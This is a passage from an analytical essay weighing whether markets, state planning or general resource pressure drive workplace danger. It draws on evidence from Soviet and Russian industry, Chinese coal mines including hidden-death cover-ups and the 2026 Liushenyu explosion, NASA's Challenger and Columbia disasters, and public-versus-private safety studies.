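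At Hanford, a capitalist country created the same combination of haste, secrecy and easy money as a planned economy did. But Mayak was more dangerous than Hanford. Its workers received much larger doses of radiation in its early years, and many of the people who built it were prisoners. The Soviet Union was poorer, had just been through a devastating war and was behind in the arms race, all of which raised *m*. Prisoners and villagers could also do little to hold officials responsible for the harm, which lowered *b*. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from planning itself.

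### After the plans ended

Russia began to privatise its enterprises rapidly in the early 1990s. Clarke, in *Mounting Accidents in Russia*, cites a 1994 newspaper report that privatised enterprises had about twice as many deaths and injuries as state-owned ones. The newspaper blamed the private sector's contempt for safety. This is the most direct evidence from the former Soviet Union that private ownership made work more dangerous.

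This is not strong evidence, however. It is unclear from the report whether the toll was a rate per worker or a total. If it was a total and privatised enterprises employed twice as many people, their workers were no more likely to get hurt. Even a higher rate could reflect which enterprises the government sold rather than the effect of privatisation, and only a quasi-experiment could rule that out.

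Privatisation also coincided with an economic collapse. Spending on new buildings and equipment had fallen by 60 per cent as a share of the economy since 1992. Almost half of the country's machinery was past its expected life, and owners who could not afford to replace it often could not afford to shut it down either. In the mines, accidents per tonne of coal rose by 58 per cent between 1990 and 1993. Miners on output-related pay sometimes disabled safety instruments, and after one disaster investigators found a methane sensor wrapped in a sack.

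Transport allows a rough comparison between competition and state control. The government split Aeroflot, the state airline, into nearly 300 companies, and Clarke reports that the new managers abandoned many of its strict maintenance procedures in response to the market. The death rate in air travel was ten times as high in 1993 as in 1987. Competition may well have made flying more dangerous, but recorded incidents also nearly tripled between 1992 and 1993 on the railways, which remained under state control.

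The economists' view also fits the Russian case. Clarke writes that the state paid most of the cost of compensation for deaths and accidents, so a private owner who saved money on safety could leave taxpayers to pay much of the compensation. Privatisation did not guarantee a hard budget constraint either, because a new owner who was short of cash could still hope to be rescued later. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003) note in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* that economists also use the concept to study economies in transition.

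### Was the Soviet Union capitalist?

Some reply that the Soviet Union was itself capitalist. The best-known version of this argument came from Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist writer in Britain, in the late 1940s. He compared the whole country to one large firm. Its factories did not compete with each other, but the state competed with the West, mainly in arms, and this forced its rulers to keep building up heavy industry at the expense of workers. In *Capitalism in Hungary*, a review in the journal of Cliff's political movement, Barker (1977) likewise treats Haraszti's book as proof that it was absurd to call Hungary socialist.

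Mayak fits Cliff's argument well, and Chernobyl also has a military link, since the ministry responsible for the reactor's design also ran the nuclear weapons programme. Representatives of the reactor's scientific managers later admitted that years of experience with military reactors had led designers to rely too much on written operating instructions. It is harder to see how the arms race explains why a Hungarian milling-machine operator didn't clamp his work, unless rivalry between states shapes every factory's targets and pay.

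Cliff's reply also changes the claim it is meant to defend, because it drops the competitive markets that Brenner and Wood blame. If military rivalry can replace the market, the cause is rivalry, which feudal lords and the American nuclear weapons programme also faced. Cliff could answer that Soviet rulers, unlike feudal lords, employed wage workers in large industries. That is a real difference, but the pressure to cut costs would still not require private profit or markets. Abolishing them in one country would not relieve the pressure while that country had powerful enemies.

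Drawing on the Trinidadian Marxist C. L. R. James, Ignatin defends another version. He argues that a class of officials controlled the Soviet state and lived off the labour of workers who owned nothing. He quotes Friedrich Engels to show that state ownership does not end capitalism. Engels joked that if it did, a Prussian proposal for state brothels would have been socialist. Ignatin holds that socialism requires workers to control production themselves.

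This version explains Red Star better because it does not depend on an arms race. Haraszti's workers were happiest making "homers", small objects such as key-holders that they made for themselves on the factory's machines, often with each other's help. This version also predicts that workplaces will become safer when workers gain real control, whoever legally owns them. But if every organisation in which managers control the work counts as capitalist, so do most ministries and armies, and blaming capitalism becomes hard to distinguish from blaming large organisations in general.

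Workplace safety in Russia got worse in the 1990s, even though military rivalry with the West fell sharply when the Soviet Union collapsed. If the arms race had been the main cause of danger at work, as in Cliff's version of the argument, safety should have improved. The decline fits the original argument about market dependence better, because Russian enterprises became more dependent on markets in the same period. This is only a rough test, since the collapse in investment could also have made work more dangerous.

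## Chinese coal mines under planning and markets

Russia's mines moved from planning to markets while its economy was collapsing, so it is hard to tell whether the move or the collapse harmed miners. China's coal industry made a similar move in a fast-growing economy. It changed again in the 2000s, when the government closed most small mines and inspected the rest more strictly.

### The Great Leap Forward

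For three decades after the 1949 revolution, most Chinese coal came from mines that the state owned and ran, which did not have to compete for customers. Wang reports in *Regulating Death at Coalmines* that around 700 people a year died in these mines in the first eight years. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country within a few years. Coal output doubled within a year and then rose by another 37 per cent. Wang records 5,098 deaths in the state mines in 1959 and 6,036 in 1960.

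Higher coal output explains only part of this increase, since deaths per tonne also peaked between 1958 and 1961. Local governments hastily opened hundreds of mines, perhaps thousands, with little thought for safety. The central government abolished the inspection system it had begun building in 1953, which it considered an unnecessary obstacle to production. The aim was to produce more coal rather than cheaper coal, and mines were not trying to undersell each other. The Great Leap is therefore a clear case of pressure to raise output without market dependence.

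State ownership cannot explain why these mines were so much more dangerous in some years than in others. By 1965 deaths had fallen to around 1,000 a year, or 4.43 per million tonnes of coal, the lowest rate of the Mao era. That year the rate was 0.54 in the United States and 6.75 in Japan, both market economies. The Chinese rate rose again early in the Cultural Revolution, a period of political turmoil that began in 1966 and shut down the inspectorate for a second time.

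Wang attributes the changes in the death rate to inspection, because the rate fell when inspectors were at work and rose sharply when they were not. But the campaigns that removed the inspectors also disrupted the mines in other ways. The rate more or less stabilised in the 1970s, once the public authorities were functioning again, although the inspectors did not return until 1978.

### When the safety budget ended

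State mines kept their soft budget constraints for most of the decade after market reforms began in the late 1970s, and they became much safer during that time. Deaths in these mines fell from 4,153 in 1979 to 1,994 in 1990. The government paid for much of the safety equipment directly, spending 1.15 billion yuan on it between 1981 and 1985.

This funding ended after 1988. Mines instead had to pay a small charge per tonne of coal into special funds, part of which was for safety. The new system worked while the government controlled the coal price and the funds. In 1992, for example, it raised the price by 1 yuan a tonne and reserved the money for measures against gas and dust. This let 86 mines that had suffered serious gas disasters improve their ventilation and monitoring.

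From 1993 the government gradually freed the coal price and lost control of how mines used the funds. A glut then pushed the price down, and state mines that were already losing money looked for any spending they could cut. Between 1996 and 2000 they were supposed to invest 840 million yuan a year in ventilation and in preventing gas explosions, dust explosions and fires, but they invested only about 400 million. Many shafts lacked adequate ventilation, and deaths at state mines largely stopped falling.

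This episode comes close to what critics of capitalism predict. The same mines, under the same owner, now had to fund themselves from sales, and they spent less than half of what they should have on safety. However, under the reform the state also withdrew money it had reserved for safety. A public hospital that lost a safety grant might cut its safety spending just as much, even though it doesn't depend on sales.

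Under the reforms, many state mines also handed control to subcontractors who ran them for short-term profit. These subcontractors had little reason to stop production for a repair that would mostly benefit the next operator. The mines laid off as many as two million workers and replaced experienced miners with young farmers on short contracts or none.

### The danger of small mines

China's growing economy needed more coal than the state mines could supply, so in 1983 the central government began encouraging almost anyone to mine it. The number of mines run by townships, villages and private owners rose from around 10,000 in 1980 to over 100,000 in 1991. By the mid-1990s these mines produced about half of the country's coal.

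Wang writes that the death rate in these small mines was on average almost ten times that in state mines. But he also reports that small mines produced half the coal and had about three quarters of the deaths, which would make their rate only three times as high. The larger figure may be relative to the biggest state mines, and owners of small mines also concealed many deaths.

Even a tenfold gap would not show that private ownership was to blame. Ventilation and gas monitoring have high fixed costs, which a mine with ten workers has to spread over very little coal. Many managers of small mines were farmers who knew little about mining, and only 49 per cent of the 8,512 who took a qualification exam in 2002 and 2003 passed. Their workers were often untrained migrants on piece rates, which rewarded long hours underground. Some differences in safety also came from the coal seams.

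Comparing state mines with one another partly separates the effect of size from that of ownership. Mines owned by local governments, which were generally smaller, consistently had higher death rates than the large "key" mines. In 2004 the key mines had a safety record like Japan's in the mid-1980s, while the local mines' record was like Japan's in about the mid-1970s.

Government crackdowns gave owners of small mines another reason to neglect safety. Because they feared that the next one would close their mines, they tried to make money quickly and avoided buying equipment that would take years to pay for itself. Local officials often protected the mines, since coal taxes paid for basic services and the officials' own salaries. Some officials secretly sat on mine boards or took bribes from owners.

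### Stricter inspectors and larger mines

In the 1990s China had about 30,000 coal mine inspectors, but most worked for particular state mines, and none could order production to stop. In 2000 the government created a national inspectorate with no responsibility for output. According to Wang, the new agency appointed and paid its own inspectors, so local governments had less power over them. In 2003 the agency inspected almost 97 per cent of registered mines.

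The government also closed nearly 60,000 of the country's 82,000 small mines between 1997 and 2003, though some reopened illegally when prices rose. From 2006 it encouraged large state mines to take over smaller ones. Shanxi, the biggest coal-producing province, had 2,200 coal producers before this consolidation and 130 by 2010. The state also resumed direct funding, putting 5.6 billion yuan into safety improvements at major state mines between 2001 and 2003.

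Official death counts fell sharply. In the table below, the totals for 2002 and 2022 come from Hou of the Chinese news outlet Jiemian News. *Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry*, a study of mine management, gives the figures for 2017, and China Labour Bulletin's *China trumpets new coal mine safety achievements in 2020* gives the total for 2020. Wang gives the rates for 2002 and 2004, and the total for 2004 is calculated from his rate and output figure. The rate for 2025 comes from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. The total for that year is this rate multiplied by the record output of 4.85 billion tonnes that Dialogue Earth reports.

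| Year | Deaths | Deaths per million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | about 7,000 | 4.64 |
| 2004 | about 5,900 | 3.08 |
| 2017 | 375 | 0.106 |
| 2020 | 225 | – |
| 2022 | 245 | – |
| 2025 | about 218 | 0.045 |

The number of deaths has barely changed since 2020, but the death rate is still falling. It was 23.7 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2024.

Han Dongfang, who directs the workers' rights group China Labour Bulletin, doubts that mines have become better at protecting people. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Miners rescued*, he attributes the fall in deaths to the closure of small mines, coal imports and lower production. Lower production cannot explain the long-term trend, because China mined about two and a half times as much coal in 2025 as in 2004.

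Closures explain more of the fall in the death rate, but not all of it. Suppose that small mines produced 40 per cent of the coal in 2002, at the top of Hou's range for that period, and that their death rate was ten times that of other mines. The other mines must then have had a rate of about 1.0 to give the national average of 4.64. Closing every small mine would have reduced the national rate to about 1.0, which is still 22 times the rate in 2025. The remaining mines must therefore have become much safer, or better at hiding deaths.

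### Booms and slumps

High demand for coal can harm miners or protect them. When prices are high, each hour of lost production costs more, so managers are less willing to stop for repairs and more tempted to exceed the mine's capacity. High demand can also bring dangerous mines back into use. When coal ran short after 2000, many small mines reopened and their high death rate returned, according to *Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry*.

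But a boom also brings in money. The price of a tonne of coal rose from 170 yuan in 2002 to more than 800 two decades later, and the profits helped to pay for safer equipment. *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (Wright, 2021) identifies the industry's economic health as one of several causes of the improvement, along with economic development and changes in the labour market. Wright thinks government policy was central to how fast and how far deaths fell.

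Slumps have the opposite effects, as the state mines' lack of investment in the late 1990s suggests. Prices fell again in the mid-2010s, and 64 miners died in major accidents in the first half of one year, compared with 21 in the same period the year before. Eco-Business' *China cites rise in coal deaths despite drive to cut output* reports that the head of the work safety agency partly blamed struggling mines for neglecting their equipment. He also blamed mines that were due to close but kept working to profit from a recent price rise.

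The Soviet factory model, which gives money and production time separate weights, fits these mines well. In a boom, a mine has more money but loses more by stopping production, so it may buy gas sensors and then ignore their alarms. In a slump, it may have time to stop but no money for sensors.

Pressure to produce comes from government as well as customers. When power shortages began in late 2021, the central government switched from talking about removing excess capacity to talking about guaranteeing the coal supply. According to Hou, some provincial governments put pressure on producers, and many mines worked near full capacity despite lax safety standards. In February 2023, 53 people died in China's worst opencast mining disaster.

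### Hidden deaths

In *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, Yang, Krul and Sims (2022) collected 180 accidents that someone had tried to conceal or play down. These accidents killed 1,053 people. Most occurred at small mines, but 19 per cent occurred at large mines, and 68 per cent at mines that held every required licence.

State ownership did not prevent concealment either. After an explosion killed 36 people at the state-owned Babao mine in 2013, the first report gave 29 deaths. An accident with 30 or more deaths brings heavier penalties and an investigation by the State Council, China's cabinet. In the cases where people admitted the accident but understated the deaths, 93 per cent of the false figures put the accident exactly one category too low.

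Local officials helped to conceal about one accident in six, including four of the five with at least 30 deaths. The government had started to link their pay and promotion to the number of deaths in their area, which gave them their own reason to hide accidents. A target for deaths can thus lead to false reports, just as a Soviet output target could.

Owners also bought the silence of victims' families, typically for two to three times the official compensation. After three men died at the Baiyun mine in 2013, the owner offered 1.3 million yuan for each man. The families received 1 million at once and were to get the rest in two instalments if the deaths stayed secret for five months. They agreed to say that the men had died of a stomach illness.

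Yang and colleagues could study only the cover-ups that failed, so nobody can use their cases to estimate how many succeeded. They are suspicious of the official success story. Wright, however, thinks safety has almost certainly improved remarkably, and simple arithmetic supports him. If the death rate had stayed at its 2002 level, about 22,500 people would have died mining the coal produced in 2025, and mines and officials would have had to hide 99 of every 100 deaths to arrive at the official figure.

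Even if owners concealed four out of five deaths, the true rate would be 0.225 per million tonnes, 95 per cent below the official rate for 2002. The real improvement would be larger, because owners were hiding deaths in 2002 as well. China Labour Bulletin, a critic of the authorities, also found that the official total for 2020 roughly matched the accidents it had recorded itself.

### What the three positions can claim

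The state mines of the 1990s support the view that capitalism is to blame, because they neglected safety once they depended on sales. So does the fall in deaths after the state closed tens of thousands of small mines and brought many others into large state-controlled firms. But these firms still sold their coal on a market, and their mines became far safer than the planned industry had ever been. The death rate in 1965 was almost 100 times that of 2025. An industry can therefore become much safer while it depends on markets, though planning may not have caused the earlier deaths, since decades of better technology explain much of the difference.

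The Great Leap is strong evidence that organisations without competitors can sacrifice safety to output, as the general view holds. A comparison of two state-owned mines in the city of Huaibei suggests that managers can resist the pressure. *Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry* reports that one mine put safety first and the other concentrated on controlling costs. The first had no accidents from 2004 to 2009, while the second had several. Although the first mine had four times as many workers, it recorded less than a quarter as many safety violations, or roughly one sixteenth as many per worker.

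The safer mine was also older and produced almost five times as much coal. It was already a model for the industry, so the researchers may have expected to find good management there. Still, both mines belonged to the state, so ownership cannot explain the gap, and neither can a pressure that every organisation feels. Defenders of the general view also have to accept that the national death rate fell by 99 per cent while the country's demand for coal kept growing.

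Economists who blame the rules can point to how little mine owners used to pay when a miner died. Before 2004 an owner paid the family about 20,000 yuan on average. Yang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that put the financial value of a miner's life at about 2 million yuan in 2008, so the owner paid roughly 1 per cent of the loss. New rules raised the minimum to 200,000 yuan in 2004, or about 10 per cent, and later to around 620,000. Fines had been even less of a deterrent. Wang found that an owner might be fined as little as 5 yuan for breaking a safety standard.

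Deaths fell quickly as *b*, the share of the loss that owners bore, increased. But the government was closing mines, replacing its inspectorate and paying for equipment in the same years, so the effect of *b* cannot be isolated in China as it could be with the Texas drilling law. Higher penalties also gave owners more reason to hide accidents. If concealing a death costs an owner less than reporting it, raising the official penalty may lead him to conceal deaths instead of preventing them.

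A recent disaster shows the limits of penalties. On 22 May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi killed at least 82 people, more than a third of the official toll for all of 2025. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) identifies the owner as a private company. The mine had a capacity of 1.2 million tonnes a year, much larger than the tiny pits of the 1990s. Fortune (2026) reports that regulators had listed it as disaster-prone in 2024 because of its gas.

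The journalists Chen and Woo report that regulators fined the company in 2025 for working in areas it had hidden from inspectors, and that it then continued to do so. When the mine exploded, 123 of the 247 people underground were apparently in tunnels outside official supervision. The company had deliberately not installed gas monitors, which would have helped inspectors find the work. Critics of capitalism can attribute the violations to a private owner's pursuit of profit, and economists can attribute them to a fine that was too small. But Caixin (2026) reports that illegal production also continues at state-owned mines.

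Those who enforce the rules may also have had something to gain. In July, ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026) reported an investigation into the top mine-safety official of a major coal region. The government also tightened safety checks across the industry, and coal output in June was 9.7 per cent lower than a year before, according to Reuters' *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident* (2026). During the Great Leap, by contrast, the government abolished inspections to raise output.

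## Public agencies in market economies

NASA, the American space agency, has no shareholders and gets most of its money from Congress. It still lost two space shuttles, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, each with seven people on board. Investigators of both accidents found that NASA had been trying to do more than its money and staff allowed. These findings seem to be strong evidence that organisations face pressure to cut costs even without a profit motive, although some of the pressure may have come from business, since NASA operates in a capitalist country and buys most of its work from private companies.

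### *Challenger* and the promise of routine flight

NASA promoted the shuttle as a routine and economical way to reach space, and both promises depended on flying often. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, an early plan was to fly every week. In 1985 the goal was 24 flights a year by 1990. The nine missions NASA flew that year already strained its staff and equipment, and the commission doubted that it could have flown the 15 planned for 1986.

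The shortages affected the people who prepared the flights. After a budget cut, NASA put off buying spare parts, and technicians went to other shuttles for 45 of the roughly 300 parts that *Challenger* required. Some contract employees worked at least 72 hours a week. Fatigue contributed to a serious mistake with liquid oxygen minutes before a planned launch in early January 1986.

Putting off the purchases made the programme more expensive, so it was not cost minimisation. Postponing $11.2 million of spending in 1986 would have cost $32.8 million over the next two years. A profitable firm could have borrowed the money and bought the parts, but NASA had to keep within its annual budget. The shortage of money therefore raised *m*, the weight on resources, even though nobody was seeking a profit.

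The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the accident with the loss of *Columbia*, describes the earlier warnings. Engineers had not expected any damage to the rings, but gas had eroded them on previous flights. In January 1985, after a shuttle had spent three very cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past the first ring and reached the second. Engineers realised they needed to test how cold affected the rings, but they did not make the tests a priority because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida.

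A year later, on the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA in a conference call that it should wait for warmer weather. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but this time they had to show that it was unsafe, which they could not do without the missing tests. Thiokol's managers discussed the matter privately, voted without the engineers and withdrew the objection. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call.

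### How damage came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote a book about the *Challenger* decision, used the term "normalization of deviance" for the acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. The *Columbia* board used her idea to explain both accidents. Engineers notice damage that the design does not allow for, study it, conclude that the shuttle can tolerate it, and approve the next flight. When similar damage occurs again, they take it as confirmation of their analysis instead of as a second warning. Somewhat worse damage then seems only a small step beyond what they have already accepted. NASA closed the O-ring problem in its reporting system in the month before the *Challenger* accident.

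This form of drift does not require anyone to skip a check. NASA held a formal review before every flight, and each review made the earlier decisions look sounder. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia board thought the comparison made sense only in hindsight, because a player knows he may die, while NASA's managers believed the danger was small.

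If Vaughan and the board are right, managers did not knowingly trade lives for money or time. Money and time still determined which problems engineers could investigate. NASA grounded the fleet, sometimes for months, for faults it classified as serious, but it kept flying with the O-ring problem, which one manager described as "just eroding rubber O-rings".

Success also made the shuttle look safer than it was. In 1989 a congressional research office estimated that between 97 and 99 per cent of flights would succeed. At 98 per cent, NASA had a 17 per cent chance of completing 87 flights in a row without losing a shuttle, which is the number it completed between the two accidents. That run was therefore weak evidence that the shuttle had become safe.

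### *Columbia* and the fixed date

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after *Challenger* to redesign the joint and reorganise its management. Its budget stopped growing in the 1990s because the Cold War had ended and politicians no longer needed to beat the Soviet Union in space. NASA's leaders kept all their major programmes, including the costly International Space Station, and looked for savings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade. The programme's workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002.

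In 1994 Daniel Goldin, who then ran NASA under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", publicly dismissed the claim that budget cuts would make the shuttle less safe. By June 1999 he was asking the White House for more money to improve safety, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2003).

A deadline added to the pressure. In 2001 NASA scheduled the launch of Node 2, a section of the space station, for 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA feared that the White House and Congress would not support expanding it further if the agency missed the date. The date was realistic at first, but as earlier flights slipped, managers kept it and squeezed more work into the remaining time, until they needed ten launches in less than 16 months.

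NASA headquarters sent out a screensaver that counted down to the target launch date for Node 2. In December 2002 managers estimated that Node 2 would probably launch one or two months late, but they kept the official date. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the *Columbia* investigation, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while ordinary workers all reported a lot of it.

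The technical problem was insulating foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch. The rules did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam often damaged its heat-resistant tiles. Technicians could replace the tiles, so NASA came to treat the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers classified this incident as less serious than earlier losses of foam from the same part of the tank, then postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after *Columbia*'s next flight.

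On that flight, in January 2003, foam struck *Columbia*'s left wing 82 seconds after launch. The investigation board described how money and deadlines affected what followed. Budget and staff cuts had weakened NASA's ability to film launches, and poor maintenance had left one of the cameras that might have recorded the damage out of focus. Engineers therefore asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers cancelled the first request and told the engineers to prove that they needed pictures, which they could hardly do without seeing the damage.

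Linda Ham, who led the mission's management team, was also preparing the next shuttle flight. Most of her questions about the foam were about whether it might delay that flight. She wrote that NASA's earlier reasoning for flying with the foam problem "was lousy then and still is". *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, 16 days after launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the launch date for Node 2, a space station module, "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled foam strikes on the shuttle. The board was right to be cautious, because NASA had been accepting foam damage for two decades, long before anyone chose the date. The deadline probably made that unsafe practice harder to correct.

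### Did the pressure come from business?

Critics of capitalism can reply that NASA was behaving like a company. Before *Challenger*, it launched satellites for paying customers. After one failed launch attempt, it moved a commercial satellite onto the next flight ahead of some of its own cargo, and the following three or four flights all slipped. But unlike a business short of money, NASA never charged customers the penalties it could have imposed when they asked to change their launch dates. President Reagan ended NASA's launches of private satellites in August 1986, and *Columbia* shows that similar pressure could return without those customers.

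Contractors are a stronger argument. In 1996 NASA handed much of the work of running the shuttle to United Space Alliance, a company owned by two large aerospace firms. The company kept 35 per cent of any savings it made and NASA kept the rest. In the model of Hart and colleagues, a contractor keeps the whole saving, so United Space Alliance had a weaker incentive to cut costs than the model assumes. It also had to meet safety conditions before it could earn performance fees. In 1995 José Garcia, a senior NASA engineer, had warned President Clinton about plans to stop having government and contractor teams check each other's work, which he considered the biggest threat to crews since *Challenger*. NASA later cut the number of compulsory inspections by more than half.

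However, the carelessness did not come only from private companies. They already supplied 87 per cent of the shuttle workforce in 1993, and the engineers who tried to stop the *Challenger* launch worked for one of them. Their managers gave way after a government official challenged the advice not to launch. A company that depends on one large customer has a commercial reason to please it, but in this case the customer that wanted to launch was a public agency.

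Business also influenced the efficiency drives. Goldin borrowed management ideas from Japanese industry, and politicians of both parties wanted private firms to do more of the government's work. The World Socialist Web Site called the cuts "criminal in character" and said the White House was responsible, helped by Congress and NASA's management. That account explains why the US government cut NASA's budget, but states without private firms also have to choose between programmes.

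NASA also had to persuade politicians that it was worth the money. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) quotes an argument that more shuttle flights made it easier to get funding but left less time for maintenance and tests. NASA depended on Congress much as a company depends on a customer. A Soviet ministry was in a similar position when it had to ask planners for resources, so this dependence is not specific to capitalism.

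Public agencies would face some pressure even without customers, contractors or efficiency drives. NASA planned to launch two space probes in May 1986 using a booster stage called Centaur, which would have carried dangerous fuel inside the shuttle. The deadline was set by the movement of the planets, not by a market, and if NASA missed it, it would have to wait a year for them to line up again. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA left safety improvements off the first two Centaurs because of the rush. After *Challenger*, it set aside more than $75 million for safety and operational improvements to them.

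The Moon programme of the 1960s suggests that plentiful money is not enough to remove the pressure on an agency either. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at almost 4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent or less in later decades, but President Kennedy had promised a landing before the end of the 1960s and the United States was racing the Soviet Union. In 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, although one fire cannot show that NASA was neglecting safety.

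NASA had ways to relieve the pressure that few competitive firms have. It could have dropped a programme or moved the Node 2 date, and it survived 32 months without a shuttle flight after *Challenger*. The recovery cost the country $12 billion, and a private launch company would probably have gone bankrupt. This supports the milder claim that capitalism makes cost-cutting harder to escape. But NASA's leaders mostly did not use this freedom until people died, so having no shareholders did little to protect the astronauts.

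### Public and private facilities under the same laws

Two disasters are too few to show whether public bodies are generally less careful than private ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares public and private American facilities that do similar work under the same environmental laws. It covers more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. The table gives the main results, which Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) summarises.

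| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Serious ("high-priority") clean air violations | 20% more likely |
| Health violations, drinking water | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations, drinking water | 29% more likely |
| Fine after a clean air violation | 20% less likely |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely |

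Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to managers' incentives. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers. The same equipment is harder to obtain for a public manager, who must first persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. A public agency also has less to lose by breaking the law, because a regulator cannot realistically close a town's only water supplier, and a fine takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect.

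Agencies can also ask politicians for help. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, and Congress then granted it an exemption. In the safety model, public managers may have both a higher *m* and a lower *b*, the share of the loss they bear. The results therefore fit the scarcity view and the economists' view, and count against the idea that public ownership alone protects people.

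Comparisons of public and private facilities provide less evidence about competition, because many private utilities are monopolies whose prices a regulator sets, so they do not have to undercut rivals. Public facilities may also have harder jobs, because governments often serve places and patients that private providers avoid. An earlier study of water suppliers by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its figures broadly agree with their own. Breaking an environmental rule also does not necessarily cause an accident. A missed water test, for example, may harm nobody, though it can hide a danger.

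Recorded injury rates are also lower in private industry than in state and local government, but the difference may reflect the kinds of jobs in each. State and local governments recorded 5.0 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2015, compared with 3.0 in private industry (Insurance Journal, 2016). The private rate had fallen to 2.3 by 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Injuries, Illnesses, and Fatalities*). Governments employ police officers and firefighters, while private industry includes millions of people in offices and shops. A fair test would compare people who do the same job, such as nurses in public and private hospitals.

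### Trade-offs in a public hospital

Researchers have watched hospital staff choose between safety and other demands. Sanford, Lavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Capturing challenges and trade-offs in healthcare work using the pressures diagram*, studied a large teaching hospital in central London. Two researchers spent 88.5 hours with staff in five areas, including surgical wards and a critical care unit. The team later identified 246 occasions when staff were under pressure. It counted a trade-off whenever staff neglected or compromised one demand to meet another.

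| Demand on staff | Times observed | Times staff compromised it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding beds and qualified staff | 48 | 5 | 10% |
| Saving time and money | 56 | 8 | 14% |
| Quality and safety | 62 | 30 | 48% |
| Personal needs, such as breaks | 19 | 14 | 74% |
| Keeping the workload manageable | 61 | 47 | 77% |

Staff at the hospital compromised quality and safety more than three times as often as they compromised efficiency. In one case, a nurse prepared medicines for several patients at once without labelling them. The hospital belonged to a public health service that does not depend on profit, so this is good evidence that staff in a public body can compromise safety to get their work done.

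The hospital only partly fits Rasmussen's model, in which workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. These nurses and doctors usually accepted too much work, missed breaks or stayed late instead. Their effort probably protected patients, but it may also have hidden the staff shortage from the people who set the budget.

We cannot tell from the study how often patients came to harm. Assigning events to categories also required judgement, since one event can involve both workload and safety. Because Sanford and colleagues studied only one hospital, they could not compare public and private staff, or a busy hospital with a quiet one.

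*Efficiency and thoroughness trade-offs in high-volume organisational routines* (2017) comes closer to the second comparison. Researchers observed eight British general practices handling prescription requests. Some relied on receptionists to process them quickly, and others gave doctors more time to check them, which staff considered safer. Most of the practices that chose speed did so because their many older or poorer patients created more work. All eight worked within the same health service, so the differences support the prediction that people become less thorough as their workload grows.

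### Public bodies with strong safety records

Some public bodies do much better, and researchers disagree about why. The high-reliability theorists studied both aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited good organisation in both cases.

Dulac and colleagues think these organisations had an easier task. Air traffic control exists mainly to prevent collisions, so its managers seldom have to choose between safety and another goal. It is also loosely coupled, in Perrow's terms. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake before two planes collide. When the system is too busy, they can hold planes on the ground. Delays mostly affect airlines and passengers, so controllers have less reason than an airline to sacrifice safety to save time.

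Aircraft carriers are less convincing evidence that an organisation can be both hurried and safe. Researchers observed them in peacetime, when commanders could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In war, those flights may have to go ahead. Dulac and colleagues also point out that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities.

Telling every organisation to put safety first does not solve NASA's problem, because any shuttle flight carries risk and someone has to decide how much risk a mission is worth. The management writers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe advise leaders to watch for small warning signs and listen to experts. But *High reliability organizations* notes that Weick and Sutcliffe pay little attention to whether an organisation has a powerful safety executive independent of its production managers. Before both shuttle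 accidents, engineers noticed warning signs but could not stop the people who controlled the schedule.

The US Navy's nuclear reactor record shows that an organisation can operate safely even when safety is not its main purpose. The navy builds submarines to fight, but by 2003 it had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed this record partly to training and partly to engineers whose authority over safety did not depend on the managers responsible for cost and schedule. It recommended similar independence for NASA. Two months after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, the navy also created SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent submarines from flooding, which it protected from most budget pressure.

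Taxpayers fund both the navy and NASA, so public ownership cannot explain why their safety records differ. Budgets and the independence of safety staff may explain part of the difference, but so may the technology. The navy had operated reactors for almost half a century, while the shuttle was still an experimental vehicle after more than a hundred flights.

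## What happens to safety when owners or finances change

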